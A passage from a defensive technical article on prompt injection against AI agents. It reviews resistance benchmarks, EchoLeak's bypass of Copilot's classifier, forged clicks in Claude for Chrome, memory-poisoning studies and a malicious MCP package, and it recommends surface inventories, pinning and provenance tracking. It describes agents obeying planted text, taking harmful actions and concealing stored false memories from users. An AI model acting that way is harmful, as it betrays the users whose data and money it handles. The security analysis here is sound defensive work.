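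Both attacks still worked well against all the defences tested, including two that had almost eliminated attacks in which the agent calls a different tool from the one the user asked for. Those two defences check whether an action is allowed, and paying an invoice is allowed. Wang and colleagues tested only GPT-4o-mini. A newer model might notice more inconsistencies, but that would not help it detect a consistent forgery.

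### How resistant current models are

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from September, both report results on a benchmark from Gray Swan. The benchmark builds on a public contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Participants tried to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. The benchmark reuses contest attacks, so they do not adapt to the model under test.

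The Opus 5 results below are for the model with extended thinking, which lets it reason before it acts, and without additional safeguards.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 | Fixed | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 15 | Fixed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 1 | Fixed | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 15 | Fixed | 20.0% |
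| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | Fixed | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 15 | Fixed | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Adapted to earlier models | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Adapted to the test cases | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 10 per scenario | By professional testers; Anthropic calls the test adaptive | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios |

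The two companies used different sets of attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on OpenAI's set than on Anthropic's, so the results don't show that Astra is four times as vulnerable as Opus 5. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

Results were better in OpenAI's internal tests, where Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks and 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions. However, these tests come from GPT-Red, and OpenAI also uses the GPT-Red approach to train its models, so the results may reflect resistance to this attacker more than resistance to a new one.

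The choice of test can reverse how models rank in resistance to prompt injection. In Anthropic's results for three versions of GPT-5.6, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own average success rates for indirect attacks, which fall in the opposite order, at 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

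Resistance also depends on what the agent is doing. In the coding test, 0.45% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 succeeded, compared with 29.7% in the browser test. Extended thinking made an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, more resistant in the coding test but less resistant in the browser test. Developers therefore can't rely on coding results to predict how a browser agent will behave.

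The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlights the most impressive result, which is that attacks succeeded in none of the 129 browser scenarios. This test used Anthropic's "auto mode", which adds detectors for incoming text and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Without these layers, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios, so the perfect score reflects the whole system, not the model alone. A sample of 129 is also too small to rule out that the whole system is vulnerable in about 2% of similar scenarios.

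Gray Swan has also begun to publish its own comparison. According to iAfrica, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer who switches to a cheaper model may lose most of the agent's resistance even if the prompt stays the same, and should repeat the tests after every switch.

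### Why the number of attempts matters

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% attack success rate as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
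|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a model is ten times as resistant, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That may deter someone who writes each e-mail by hand, but not someone with a program that sends thousands.

Published results show that the independence assumption often fails. The next table compares the formula's predictions with measurements. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

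| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's chances in all four cases, probably in large part because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of all scenarios have a success rate of 2% per attempt and the other half can't be attacked at all. Using the average rate of 1%, the formula gives a success rate of about 63% after 100 attempts, but the attacker has actually succeeded in about 43% of scenarios.

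The computer-use test is an extreme example. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, an average of 0.54%, but all of them were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. The average therefore understates the danger for a developer whose agent does a job like that one, and overstates it for the other 13.

An attacker who learns from each failure can still get past a request to ignore instructions in the data. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually have less opportunity to learn this way than its tests allow, because they don't know exactly how the target works and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Repeated attempts only make detection more likely if someone is monitoring them.

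An attacker may not need repeated attempts on one target. Anthropic notes that a single text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and the attack works 0.2% of the time, the attacker can expect about 20 successes. This average is the same whether or not the agents' failures are independent, but the actual number may vary widely if the agents all use the same model.

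### When these measures are worth using

Developers should normally use these measures, because they take little effort and prevent some attacks. David C points to Microsoft's finding that marking data sections makes injection harder, and says even XML tags around outside text can help. A warning may also prevent accidents, such as an assistant following instructions in a newsletter that were meant for human readers.

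Training has done much more than prompts to make models resist injected instructions. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attackers given 200 attempts at Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards. In July, Opus 5 failed in only one of 14 scenarios in a similar test. Choosing a resistant model may therefore be the most useful step a developer can take inside the prompt loop.

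Developers should rely on these measures only if the system would remain acceptable when the measures fail. To check this, a developer can assume that the model follows instructions in a stranger's text once and work out what happens next. If an assistant can only sort newsletters into folders, the user loses a few minutes looking for a misfiled one, but if it can pay any amount to any account, the user might lose their savings.

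The expected loss depends on how often attacks succeed and how much damage each success does. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 hostile texts a year, 0.2% of them (about two) succeed, and each success leads to only one unapproved payment. If code outside the model limits each unapproved payment to $50, the expected loss is at most $100 a year. With a limit of $50,000, it could be $100,000, and making the model ten times as resistant would still leave an expected loss of $10,000.

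OpenAI's test of a real vending machine shows that a badly chosen limit can still allow losses. GPT-Red practised in a simulation, then attacked the AI agent that Andon Labs had built to run the machine. The Hacker News reports that GPT-Red got the agent to cancel another customer's order, cut the price of an expensive item to the $0.50 minimum, and order a new $100 item for $0.50. That minimum may be reasonable for a packet of crisps, but it allowed a loss of $99.50 on the $100 item.

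## Checking only the user's message

A warning in the system prompt applies to everything the model reads, but a check in the surrounding code applies only where a developer has put it. Many developers put one only on the chat box, and programs that do check other text may check it less strictly. The usual gaps are retrieved pages, documents, tool results, tool descriptions and minor parts of the interface, such as a search field.

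An attacker who has a choice of surfaces will use the weakest, so the average protection across surfaces is a poor measure of the risk. Suppose an agent has ten surfaces, nine with a check that stops 99% of attacks and one with no check. The average across surfaces is about 89%, but no attack through the unchecked surface is stopped.

### Why developers concentrate on the chat box

In a simple chatbot, the user is the only outsider who can write to the model, so developers come to assume that attacks will come from the user. They often keep this assumption when the chatbot can also read e-mail and web pages, although the user is then more likely to be the victim than the attacker. The new text also seems to come from inside the system. When an e-mail assistant searches the mailbox, its own function returns text from the company's server, and nothing in the code shows that a stranger wrote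 it.

AWS's Well-Architected guidance for agents names two anti-patterns of this kind. One is checking direct user input but not the content the agent retrieves from outside. The other is checking several surfaces but leaving at least one unchecked, for example by putting a detector on user messages but not on tool outputs. AWS considers retrieved content the surface developers miss most often.

AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* describes five levels of maturity. At the lowest, any validation runs only on user messages, and the program accepts everything else unchecked. At the second, developers run a detector mainly on user inputs and cover tool outputs and other surfaces inconsistently. The third level is the first at which every agent has a list of its surfaces and a control for each. AWS sells the detector it recommends, but a developer could use the same scale with any product.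 The document gives no figures for how many companies are at each level.

### EchoLeak: a closed chat and an open mailbox

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and Teams chats and adding relevant passages to the model's prompt. Only people inside the organisation can use the chat, but an outsider could still steal data from Copilot's context by sending an employee an e-mail. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes this flaw, CVE-2025-32711, which Ravia's team at Aim Security found.

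The employee did not have to open the e-mail. Copilot's search only had to return it as relevant when he asked a question. The researchers made this more likely by writing the e-mail to match many workplace topics. Instructions in the e-mail then led the model to put confidential information from elsewhere in its context into the address of an image. The application displaying the answer automatically requested the image, and the request carried the information to the attacker's server.

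Restricting who could use the chat gave no protection, because the attacker never used it. Microsoft had a classifier to keep injected instructions away from the model, but the researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the e-mail's human recipient without mentioning AI. Microsoft also removed outside links from Copilot's answers and limited where the page could load images from. But the link filter missed some ways of writing a link, and an approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request.

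Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) propose sorting sources into trust tiers. The assistant would answer only from internal sources unless the user asked it to include outside mail. By default, a stranger's e-mail would not enter the prompt for a question about an internal project. This restriction would make Copilot less useful for projects that involve suppliers, and the risk would return whenever a user included the suppliers' mail. Reddy and Gujral worked from public accounts and did not test their proposals.

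Aim's researchers had a working demonstration in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before anyone published it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data left from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and their employer's monitoring might have recorded nothing. A company that checks and logs only what its employees type would struggle to notice either attack.

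### A search field next to the chat

An app can filter some of its inputs more strictly than others. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports on an assistant that the vendor Rein Security examined in March 2026. A classifier appeared to limit its chat to shopping, but the app's ordinary search field had weaker filtering, and Rein's researchers used that field as their main entry point.

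A search field is easy to overlook because in an older shop it only looks up words in a product list. Once an agent reads what customers type there, they can use the field to give it instructions, as they can in the chat. The retailer's classifier may not have been a strong defence even in the chat, since it checked whether messages were about shopping rather than whether they contained prompt injections.

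Rein describes a five-stage attack that needed no privileged access. The assistant's product comparison feature fetched outside web pages, which gave an attacker another place to plant text. The researchers also compared how the app processed search queries and got the assistant to disclose parts of its prompt and details of its tools. They say they then ran code in the agent's backend, and they found Google Maps keys in the app's traffic.

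Rein, a vendor, does not name the retailer for legal reasons, so outsiders cannot check its account. Rein says it reported the flaws on 13 March and the retailer had not fixed them by 16 July. It also says its researchers modified no production systems and saw no other users' data. A weaker filter on a search field is easy to believe, but the claim about running code is much more serious and needs better evidence.

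Rein concludes that LLM gateways, which inspect a model's prompts and responses, are not enough to protect agents because they cannot observe tool calls or content retrieval. This depends on where the gateway is. A gateway in front of the whole agent receives only the customer's question and the final answer, but one between the agent's program and the model also receives each retrieved page as part of the next prompt and can check it there.

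### A click the user did not make

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension from Anthropic that can act on websites where the user is signed in. In late April 2026, the security company LayerX found that the extension trusted any script running on claude.ai, Anthropic's site. Other extensions can run scripts there, so a rogue extension could send Claude its own prompts. LayerX called the flaw ClaudeBleed.

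Anthropic responded in May by accepting only nine fixed tasks from the page, according to The Hacker News (2026). Three of them read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. This was an improvement because a script could no longer submit its own prompt.

Manifold Security, another security company, then found that a script could still start any of the nine tasks. The extension starts a task when it detects a click on a certain button on claude.ai. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension did not check the mark, so it accepted forged clicks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that the May patch restricted which requests could be made, but not who could make them.

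The harm depended on the user's settings. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, and Manifold scored the flaw at 7.7 out of 10. If she had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran immediately, and Manifold scored the flaw at 9.6. Switching between Anthropic's models made no difference, because the fault was in the extension's code.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and later closed it, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which "remains open pending a complete fix". Manifold found the same code in the version released on 7 July, and The Hacker News confirmed this by unpacking the extension. Anthropic had not responded publicly by 14 July.

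It is unclear whether the forged click was later fixed. Borah's *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks* (2026) reported in September that ClaudeBleed was closed, but did not mention the forged click. Other companies have this kind of problem too. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes how one extension could take over AI features in five products, including Chrome and Edge.

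### What a message asks and who sent it

Checking a message's content does not establish who sent it, which requires authentication. Claude for Chrome checked content strictly, accepting only nine different requests, but it did not authenticate the sender. It therefore could not distinguish the user's request from an identical one sent by a script. No improvement to the content check would have fixed this, because the script was sending a request that was already allowed.

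The e-mail assistant could run into the same problem if its developer added a "Summarise my inbox" button to a web page.

| Input | Content check | Sender check |
|---|---|---|
| The user clicks the button | Passes | Passes |
| A rogue extension forges the click | Passes | Fails |
| The user pastes in a web page with a hidden instruction | May fail | Passes |
| An impostor writes in the accountant's name to ask for bank statements | May fail | Fails |

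The third row shows why authentication can't replace a content check. Authentication identifies who sent a message, but the sender may not have written all of it. For example, a colleague with a verified address can forward a stranger's e-mail without reading it to the end.

Approvals are inputs too, and developers should authenticate them with particular care because they allow other actions. LayerX found that a script could satisfy Claude's requests for confirmation by sending approvals repeatedly. Similarly, The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports that a script could approve Claude's actions because the prompts appeared on a page it controlled. According to the researchers, Anthropic plans to retire the feature. A window that web pages and other extensions can't reach is a safer place to ask for approval.

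Before running a tool call, an agent's program should also check that the model returned it. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes software from three companies that accepted anything in the form of a tool call. In several of the attacks the model never ran, so system prompts and content filters could not stop them. AWS fixed its flaw, CVE-2026-18830, by rejecting any tool call that a caller supplies. Google and Vercel also released fixes.

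The three flaws differed in how easy they were to exploit. AWS's required the attacker to be an authenticated user, and Vercel's required the attacker to have code already running inside the agent's sandbox. In each case, the attacker could do only what the agent's tools allowed. Still, a format check would have accepted the forged calls, because they were well formed.

### An inventory of input surfaces

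Developers can find most of these gaps before an attacker does by making an inventory, which takes four steps.

1. List every surface. A list made from memory tends to contain the chat box and little else, so the developer should start from the code that builds the prompt and trace each piece of text back to its source. The list should include search fields, file names, error messages, tool descriptions, approvals, and any route by which a tool call can reach the program. It should also include stored memory, tools that can change after installation, and messages from other agents.
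2. Record who can write to each surface. The question is who could write there, even if they normally don't. Anyone can send the user an e-mail, and a browser extension may be able to press a button on a web page.
3. Assign a control to each surface. This might be a detector, a closed set of values, a check on the sender, or a limit on which sites the agent can fetch. AWS advises flagging every surface that has no control. Sometimes the cheapest solution is to remove a surface, for example by no longer giving the model the names of attachments.
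4. Test each path with a harmless marker, a made-up string such as "heron-4471" that appears nowhere else and asks for nothing.

For the test, the developer adds a temporary rule beside each check to block the marker. A tester then places the marker on one surface at a time, uses the agent normally, and searches the logged prompts. If the marker appears in a prompt, that text reached the model without passing through a working check. Using a different marker for each surface makes it easier to trace one that turns up somewhere unexpected. To test a check on the sender, the tester uses a script to make a harmless request, which the program should refuse.

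The results for the e-mail assistant might look like this. They are invented.

| Surface | Who can write to it | Control | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | The user, and the author of anything she pastes in | Detector | Blocked |
| Message body | Anyone who can e-mail her | Detector | Blocked |
| Subject line | Anyone who can e-mail her | Detector | Marker reached the model |
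| Attachment's file name | Anyone who can e-mail her | None | Marker reached the model |
| Delivery error | The mail server's operator, and anyone whose text the server repeats | Only known error codes accepted | Blocked |
| "Summarise my inbox" button | The user, and any script on the page | Fixed request, and the click must come from a person | Scripted click refused |

The most useful result concerns the subject line, which the developer believed the detector covered. The program runs the detector only when the assistant opens a message, but the search tool returns subject lines before then. Someone reviewing the design on paper could easily have missed this.

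Developers need to repeat the inventory because a new tool or data source can add an input surface. Reddy and Gujral recommend testing every new source or feature before and after release, and turning each failure into a permanent test. Because the markers are harmless, developers can run these tests automatically with every new version.

### Full coverage by a weak check

A marker test shows that a check runs on a path, but not that the check can recognise an attack. Microsoft's classifier might well have passed such a test, yet it missed the EchoLeak e-mail. Ravia explains that injections vary so much in topic, tone and language that a good classifier needs a lot of training data, and that good collections of real injections are scarce. The EchoLeak e-mail was especially hard to classify because its instructions could have been meant for the person receiving it.

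The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues often got past every detector they tested. Putting one of those detectors on all ten of an agent's surfaces leaves none unchecked, but a determined attacker will probably still get through. AWS suggests configuring one detector and applying it at every boundary, with adjustments for each surface. This keeps the rules consistent, but wording that gets past the detector on one surface will often get past it on the others.

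Wider coverage also causes more false alarms, because an agent usually reads far more text than its user types. A developer shouldn't apply the same threshold everywhere. AWS recommends matching the strictness of each check to the likelihood and impact of an attack. The e-mail assistant's developer might start by tightening the checks on message bodies, because any stranger can write one and the assistant can send mail after reading it. The developer can tighten the chat box's checks later if only the mailbox's owner types there.

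## Checking an input once and trusting it afterwards

An agent's program can check every input and still act on an attacker's text if it assumes that an input stays safe once it has passed. The input may change later, or it may come to influence the agent in a way the check didn't cover.

Older software has a similar flaw, which programmers call "time of check to time of use". Suppose a program with administrator rights checks that a user may edit a file, then opens it by name. If the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file between the two steps, the program edits the password file. The usual fix is to open the file first and then check the opened file, so the user can't swap it in between.

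The gap between check and use often lasts milliseconds in a file system, but it can last for weeks in an agent, so the attacker doesn't need good timing. Cursor's allow-list had such a gap, because an attacker could change what a command did after the user had approved it.

### How a web page becomes the agent's own note

Memory poisoning means getting false or malicious content into an agent's long-term memory, where it can influence later sessions. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint in which a travel assistant reads a web page containing text hidden from human readers, stores a claim from it as a useful fact, and later recommends a fake booking provider. The table uses invented wording to trace such an entry through an assistant that also summarises what it reads.

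| Stage | What the program holds | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | A travel advisory with some hidden text | Nothing yet |
| Extracted text | The visible and hidden parts together, as plain text | Which parts a person could have seen |
| Summary | "Provider X handles emergency bookings" | Which page made the claim |
| Memory | The same sentence, next to the user's own booking preferences | That the claim came from outside |
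| Action, weeks later | A recommendation to book with Provider X | Any reason to doubt it |

A check on the page might detect the hidden text, but a check on the stored sentence has much less evidence to use, because the sentence looks like something the user might have said. The program had the page's address at the first stage and could have saved it with the sentence.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways for text to enter an agent's memory. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to store something, apply a standing rule to keep useful information, summarise a conversation when the context is full or the session ends, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. The paper found that prompts for summarising typically do not tell the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources. Programs also tend to store whatever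 the model writes without checking it.

Some agents revise their stored procedures after each run and treat every step that ran without an error as validated. A harmful step can then become more established each time the agent repeats it.

### One poisoned result, followed through later sessions

Early attacks on memory were less practical. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), one required the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which wouldn't work on a memory system that removes duplicates. In more recent experiments, one exposure was enough.

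*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) joined tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark into long sequences. Each task had a fresh context, so an earlier task could influence a later one only through memory or changes the agent had made in its simulated workplace. The only attack was text added to one tool result during the first task. The researchers ran 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks with each of five open-source memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model.

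The last two columns below show how often the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session. The "optimised" text is an attack that another model repeatedly rewrote using feedback from practice runs.

| Memory system | Plain text stored | Later sessions that retrieved it | Sequences affected, plain text | Sequences affected, optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 46% | 71% |
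| Memora | 98% | 86% | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 15% | 40% |

Four of the systems almost always stored the attack in some form, so the differences between them arose mostly after that step. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the attacker's text word for word, but its search returned only short facts that didn't include it.

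Testing only the first session would miss much of the danger. With the optimised text and Graphiti, the attack succeeded in the first session 4% of the time but affected a later session in 30% of sequences. In a separate test with mixed tasks, the attack was weaker when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. Letta's agent never carried out the attacker's goal there, but Memora's did so at least once in 45% of runs.

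### One e-mail and a false memory

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested whether a single e-mail could plant a false memory in an agent without the user noticing. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the memory, did not reveal this in its reply, and behaved differently in a later session because of the memory.

In 56 test cases, the attack succeeded more often when the agent checked the inbox on a schedule than when the user asked it to check. The rates were 87.5% and 75.0% against OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, running on GPT-5.4. They were 71.4% and 48.2% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five simpler, hand-written attacks never succeeded against either model.

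These results come from conditions that favoured the attack. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) points out that each test began with the e-mail already in the inbox, so spam filters could not stop it. Zhang and colleagues also started with 200 candidate cases and kept the 108 in which the false memory changed the agent's behaviour when they wrote it directly into the agent's memory. The rates therefore apply to false memories that were known to work once stored.

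In another test, the user asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. The full attack then succeeded in only 1.8% of cases on OpenClaw, because the agent's replies usually revealed the attack. But the agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have had to read the report and delete the entry.

A model's resistance to one attack is weak evidence that it will resist another. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) put a reusable attack template in documents. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false memories, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 that were meant to influence an agent's actions. But the same Claude model stored 73.2% when tested with the e-mails from Zhang and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts and memory tools.

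### A tool that changed after fifteen clean versions

A developer may carefully review and approve a tool, and the next update may then change what it does. This happened with postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send e-mail through the Postmark service. It used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents.

In September 2025, the security company Koi discovered that version 1.0.16 of the package had added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing e-mail to an address controlled by the package's developer. Koi found that the first fifteen versions had worked as advertised.

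None of the text checks described so far would have caught this. The model returned an ordinary call to send a message, the tool added the extra recipient afterwards, and the model received confirmation that the message had been sent. A user who approved each message would have seen only the intended recipient.

The fifteen clean versions of the Postmark-MCP package may have covered only two days. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. The number of versions is therefore a poor measure of how long anyone had used the tool safely.

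The damage is also uncertain. Koi guessed that 3,000 to 15,000 e-mails a day were going to the attacker, assuming that 20% of about 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a different organisation. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm, the public registry that hosted it. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, and Koi sells a product that screens packages. But Koi was right to warn that deleting the package from npm did not affect the copies people had already installed.

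### Pinning a tool to the version someone reviewed

Pinning a package means the program accepts only the exact version a developer approved. The developer records the package's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. If one character changes, so does the hash, and the program refuses the new version until someone has reviewed it. The program should also pin each tool's name, description and parameters, which the model also reads.

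Pinning would have protected anyone who had approved an earlier version of postmark-mcp. It would also have helped in March 2026, when a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to models, was available for three hours. Help Net Security reports nearly 47,000 downloads in that time.

Pinning does not help someone whose first installation is the malicious version. According to Koi, the attacker copied the code from Postmark's official repository, which had the same name as the package. Checking who published the package could have prevented someone from installing the wrong one. Pinning also covers only what the developer can inspect. If a tool runs on its supplier's server, the supplier can change the code while the description and its hash stay the same. The developer then has to limit what data the tool receives.

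### A website that helps five times

A source can also change its behaviour after earning a good record. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built websites that gave coding agents five pieces of correct help that the agents could verify. The sixth page presented a harmful action as the next step of the task. For example, an agent settling travel expenses might send an unauthorised letter in its company's name.

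The researchers created 56 scenarios by combining eight kinds of office work with seven kinds of harm, such as leaking data or deleting files. The agents worked in simulated company systems and found the sites through a local search engine. An attack counted as successful only if the server recorded the harmful change, regardless of what the agent reported. In every scenario, the agent could have finished its task without taking the harmful action.

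The attack succeeded in an average of 71.4% of scenarios: 85.7% against Codex with GPT-5.5, 67.9% against ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash and 60.7% against QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus. Four existing types of injection had average success rates between 19.6% and 32.1%. Sites that gave only genuine help caused no harmful actions.

That comparison favours the long con, because the other attacks came without any earlier help. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which two of the other attacks came after the same amount of help as the long con.

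| Attack | Codex, no help first | Codex, five helps first | ZCode, no help first | ZCode, five helps first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long con | 25.0% | 85.7% | 37.5% | 67.9% |
| Injection adapted to the page | 23.2% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 55.4% |
| Injection refined by trial and error | 14.3% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 51.8% |

Earlier help from the site made all three attacks more successful on both agents. On ZCode, it also removed much of the long con's advantage. But help alone was not enough. When the researchers took the invented company policy out of the final page, success against Codex fell from 85.7% to 12.5%, even though the site still helped five times.

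They use the word "trust" to describe the agents' behaviour and do not claim to know what happens inside the models. A simpler explanation may be that after an agent has followed five steps from one site, a sixth looks like part of the same procedure.

Each scenario allowed two attempts, so the success rate for a single attempt could be as low as half the published figure. The breakdown by type of harm is also inconsistent, because it lists unauthorised letters and notices as succeeding in all 24 tests but describes ZCode as resisting almost all of them.

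In a test on the public web, the researchers published only the helpful pages. ZCode found the right page in 46 of 56 scenarios and used it in 43. This shows that an agent can find and follow such a site, but the researchers did not test the harmful step there.

### Source, expiry and permission

It is safer to store each memory entry's origin in a separate field. Ordinary code should fill in this field, because an attacker's text could influence a label written by the model. The e-mail assistant's memory might look like this.

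| Entry | Source | Confirmed by the user | Expires | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accountant's address | User's message | Yes | Never | Sending mail |
| "The plumber has changed banks" | E-mail from outside | No | After 30 days | Answering questions, but not payments |
| "Provider X handles emergency bookings" | Web page | No | After 7 days | Quoting, with the page's address |

A summary should inherit the lowest level of trust and the earliest expiry date among its sources. Otherwise, an attacker's claim becomes more trusted, or lasts longer, each time the agent rewrites it. Yang and colleagues found that, with A-MEM and the optimised text, about 63% of the later sessions that retrieved the attack got at least part of it from entries that the system had created or changed after the first session. Deleting the original entry would not have been enough. When one agent passes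 text to another, it also has to pass on the record of where the text came from.

Expiry limits how long a missed attack can do harm, which matters because an attack's influence doesn't reliably fade from memory systems on its own. In sequences of up to 60 sessions, the influence declined with four of the systems. But with Letta, the agent still carried out the attacker's goal in about 15% of sessions that took place more than 30 sessions after the attack.

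The program should check an entry again when it is about to influence an action. Running the same detector on the same text will mostly repeat the first answer. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, a detector missed 91.6% of the malicious e-mails, and a second pass would probably have missed most of them again. The later check is useful because it can also consider the proposed action and the user's current request, which were not available at the first check. For example, a note that says "The plumber has changed banks" is harmless until the assistant is about to make a payment.

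A source's good record should never widen its permissions by itself. A site that has given correct advice five times may deserve a higher place in the search results, but it has no more right to authorise a payment than before. Xu and colleagues propose three conditions for any sensitive action. The request must come from the user or a system rule, or have the user's explicit approval. There must be no safe way to finish the task without the action. A permission table must also allow the requester to have the action carried out.

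With this rule, the long con failed in all 56 scenarios on both agents tested, and the agents completed every task. But the researchers put the rule in the system prompt, so the model had to apply it. They also did not test attacks designed to get around the rule. Code could enforce at least the source check and the permission table. It is harder to write code that decides whether an action is necessary, and that decision may need the user's judgement.

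### What repeated checks cost

Comparing hashes is quick, but reviewing the changes takes time. Of the 53 agent projects in the OWASP survey that Help Net Security describes, seven released updates at least daily, and the fastest averaged one every eight hours. Few teams can read that much code, and a team that approves every update without reading it gains little from pinning.

A waiting period takes less work. A team that installed routine updates only after two weeks would have avoided both the LiteLLM backdoor and the bad version of postmark-mcp. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report on postmark-mcp to 25 September, eight days after the bad version came out, so a one-week wait would have been too short. Waiting also leaves known flaws unrepaired, so security fixes need a faster route with a proper review.

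Checks on memory cause false alarms. If the e-mail assistant retrieves ten entries in each of 50 sessions a day, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them, the assistant loses about five useful entries a day. If the program checks only unconfirmed entries from outside that are about to affect a message or payment, there might be ten checks a day and one false alarm every ten days. However, a false memory can still distort an answer that leads to no action.

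Checking memory entries one at a time can also miss an attack that builds up gradually. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher's account of 2,614 simulated attack sequences, reports that slow changes could pass checks on individual steps and show their effects only in later interactions. A developer can look for such changes by comparing the whole memory with a copy from a month earlier. The user of a personal assistant might be able to do this in a few minutes if the program lists only new entries from outside, with their sources.

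## Trusting the output of other agents

When one agent passes a web page's claims to another, the second agent usually reads only the message, not the page. An attacker may have written that page, but developers tend to treat the message as a trusted instruction because it comes from their own software in a format they designed.

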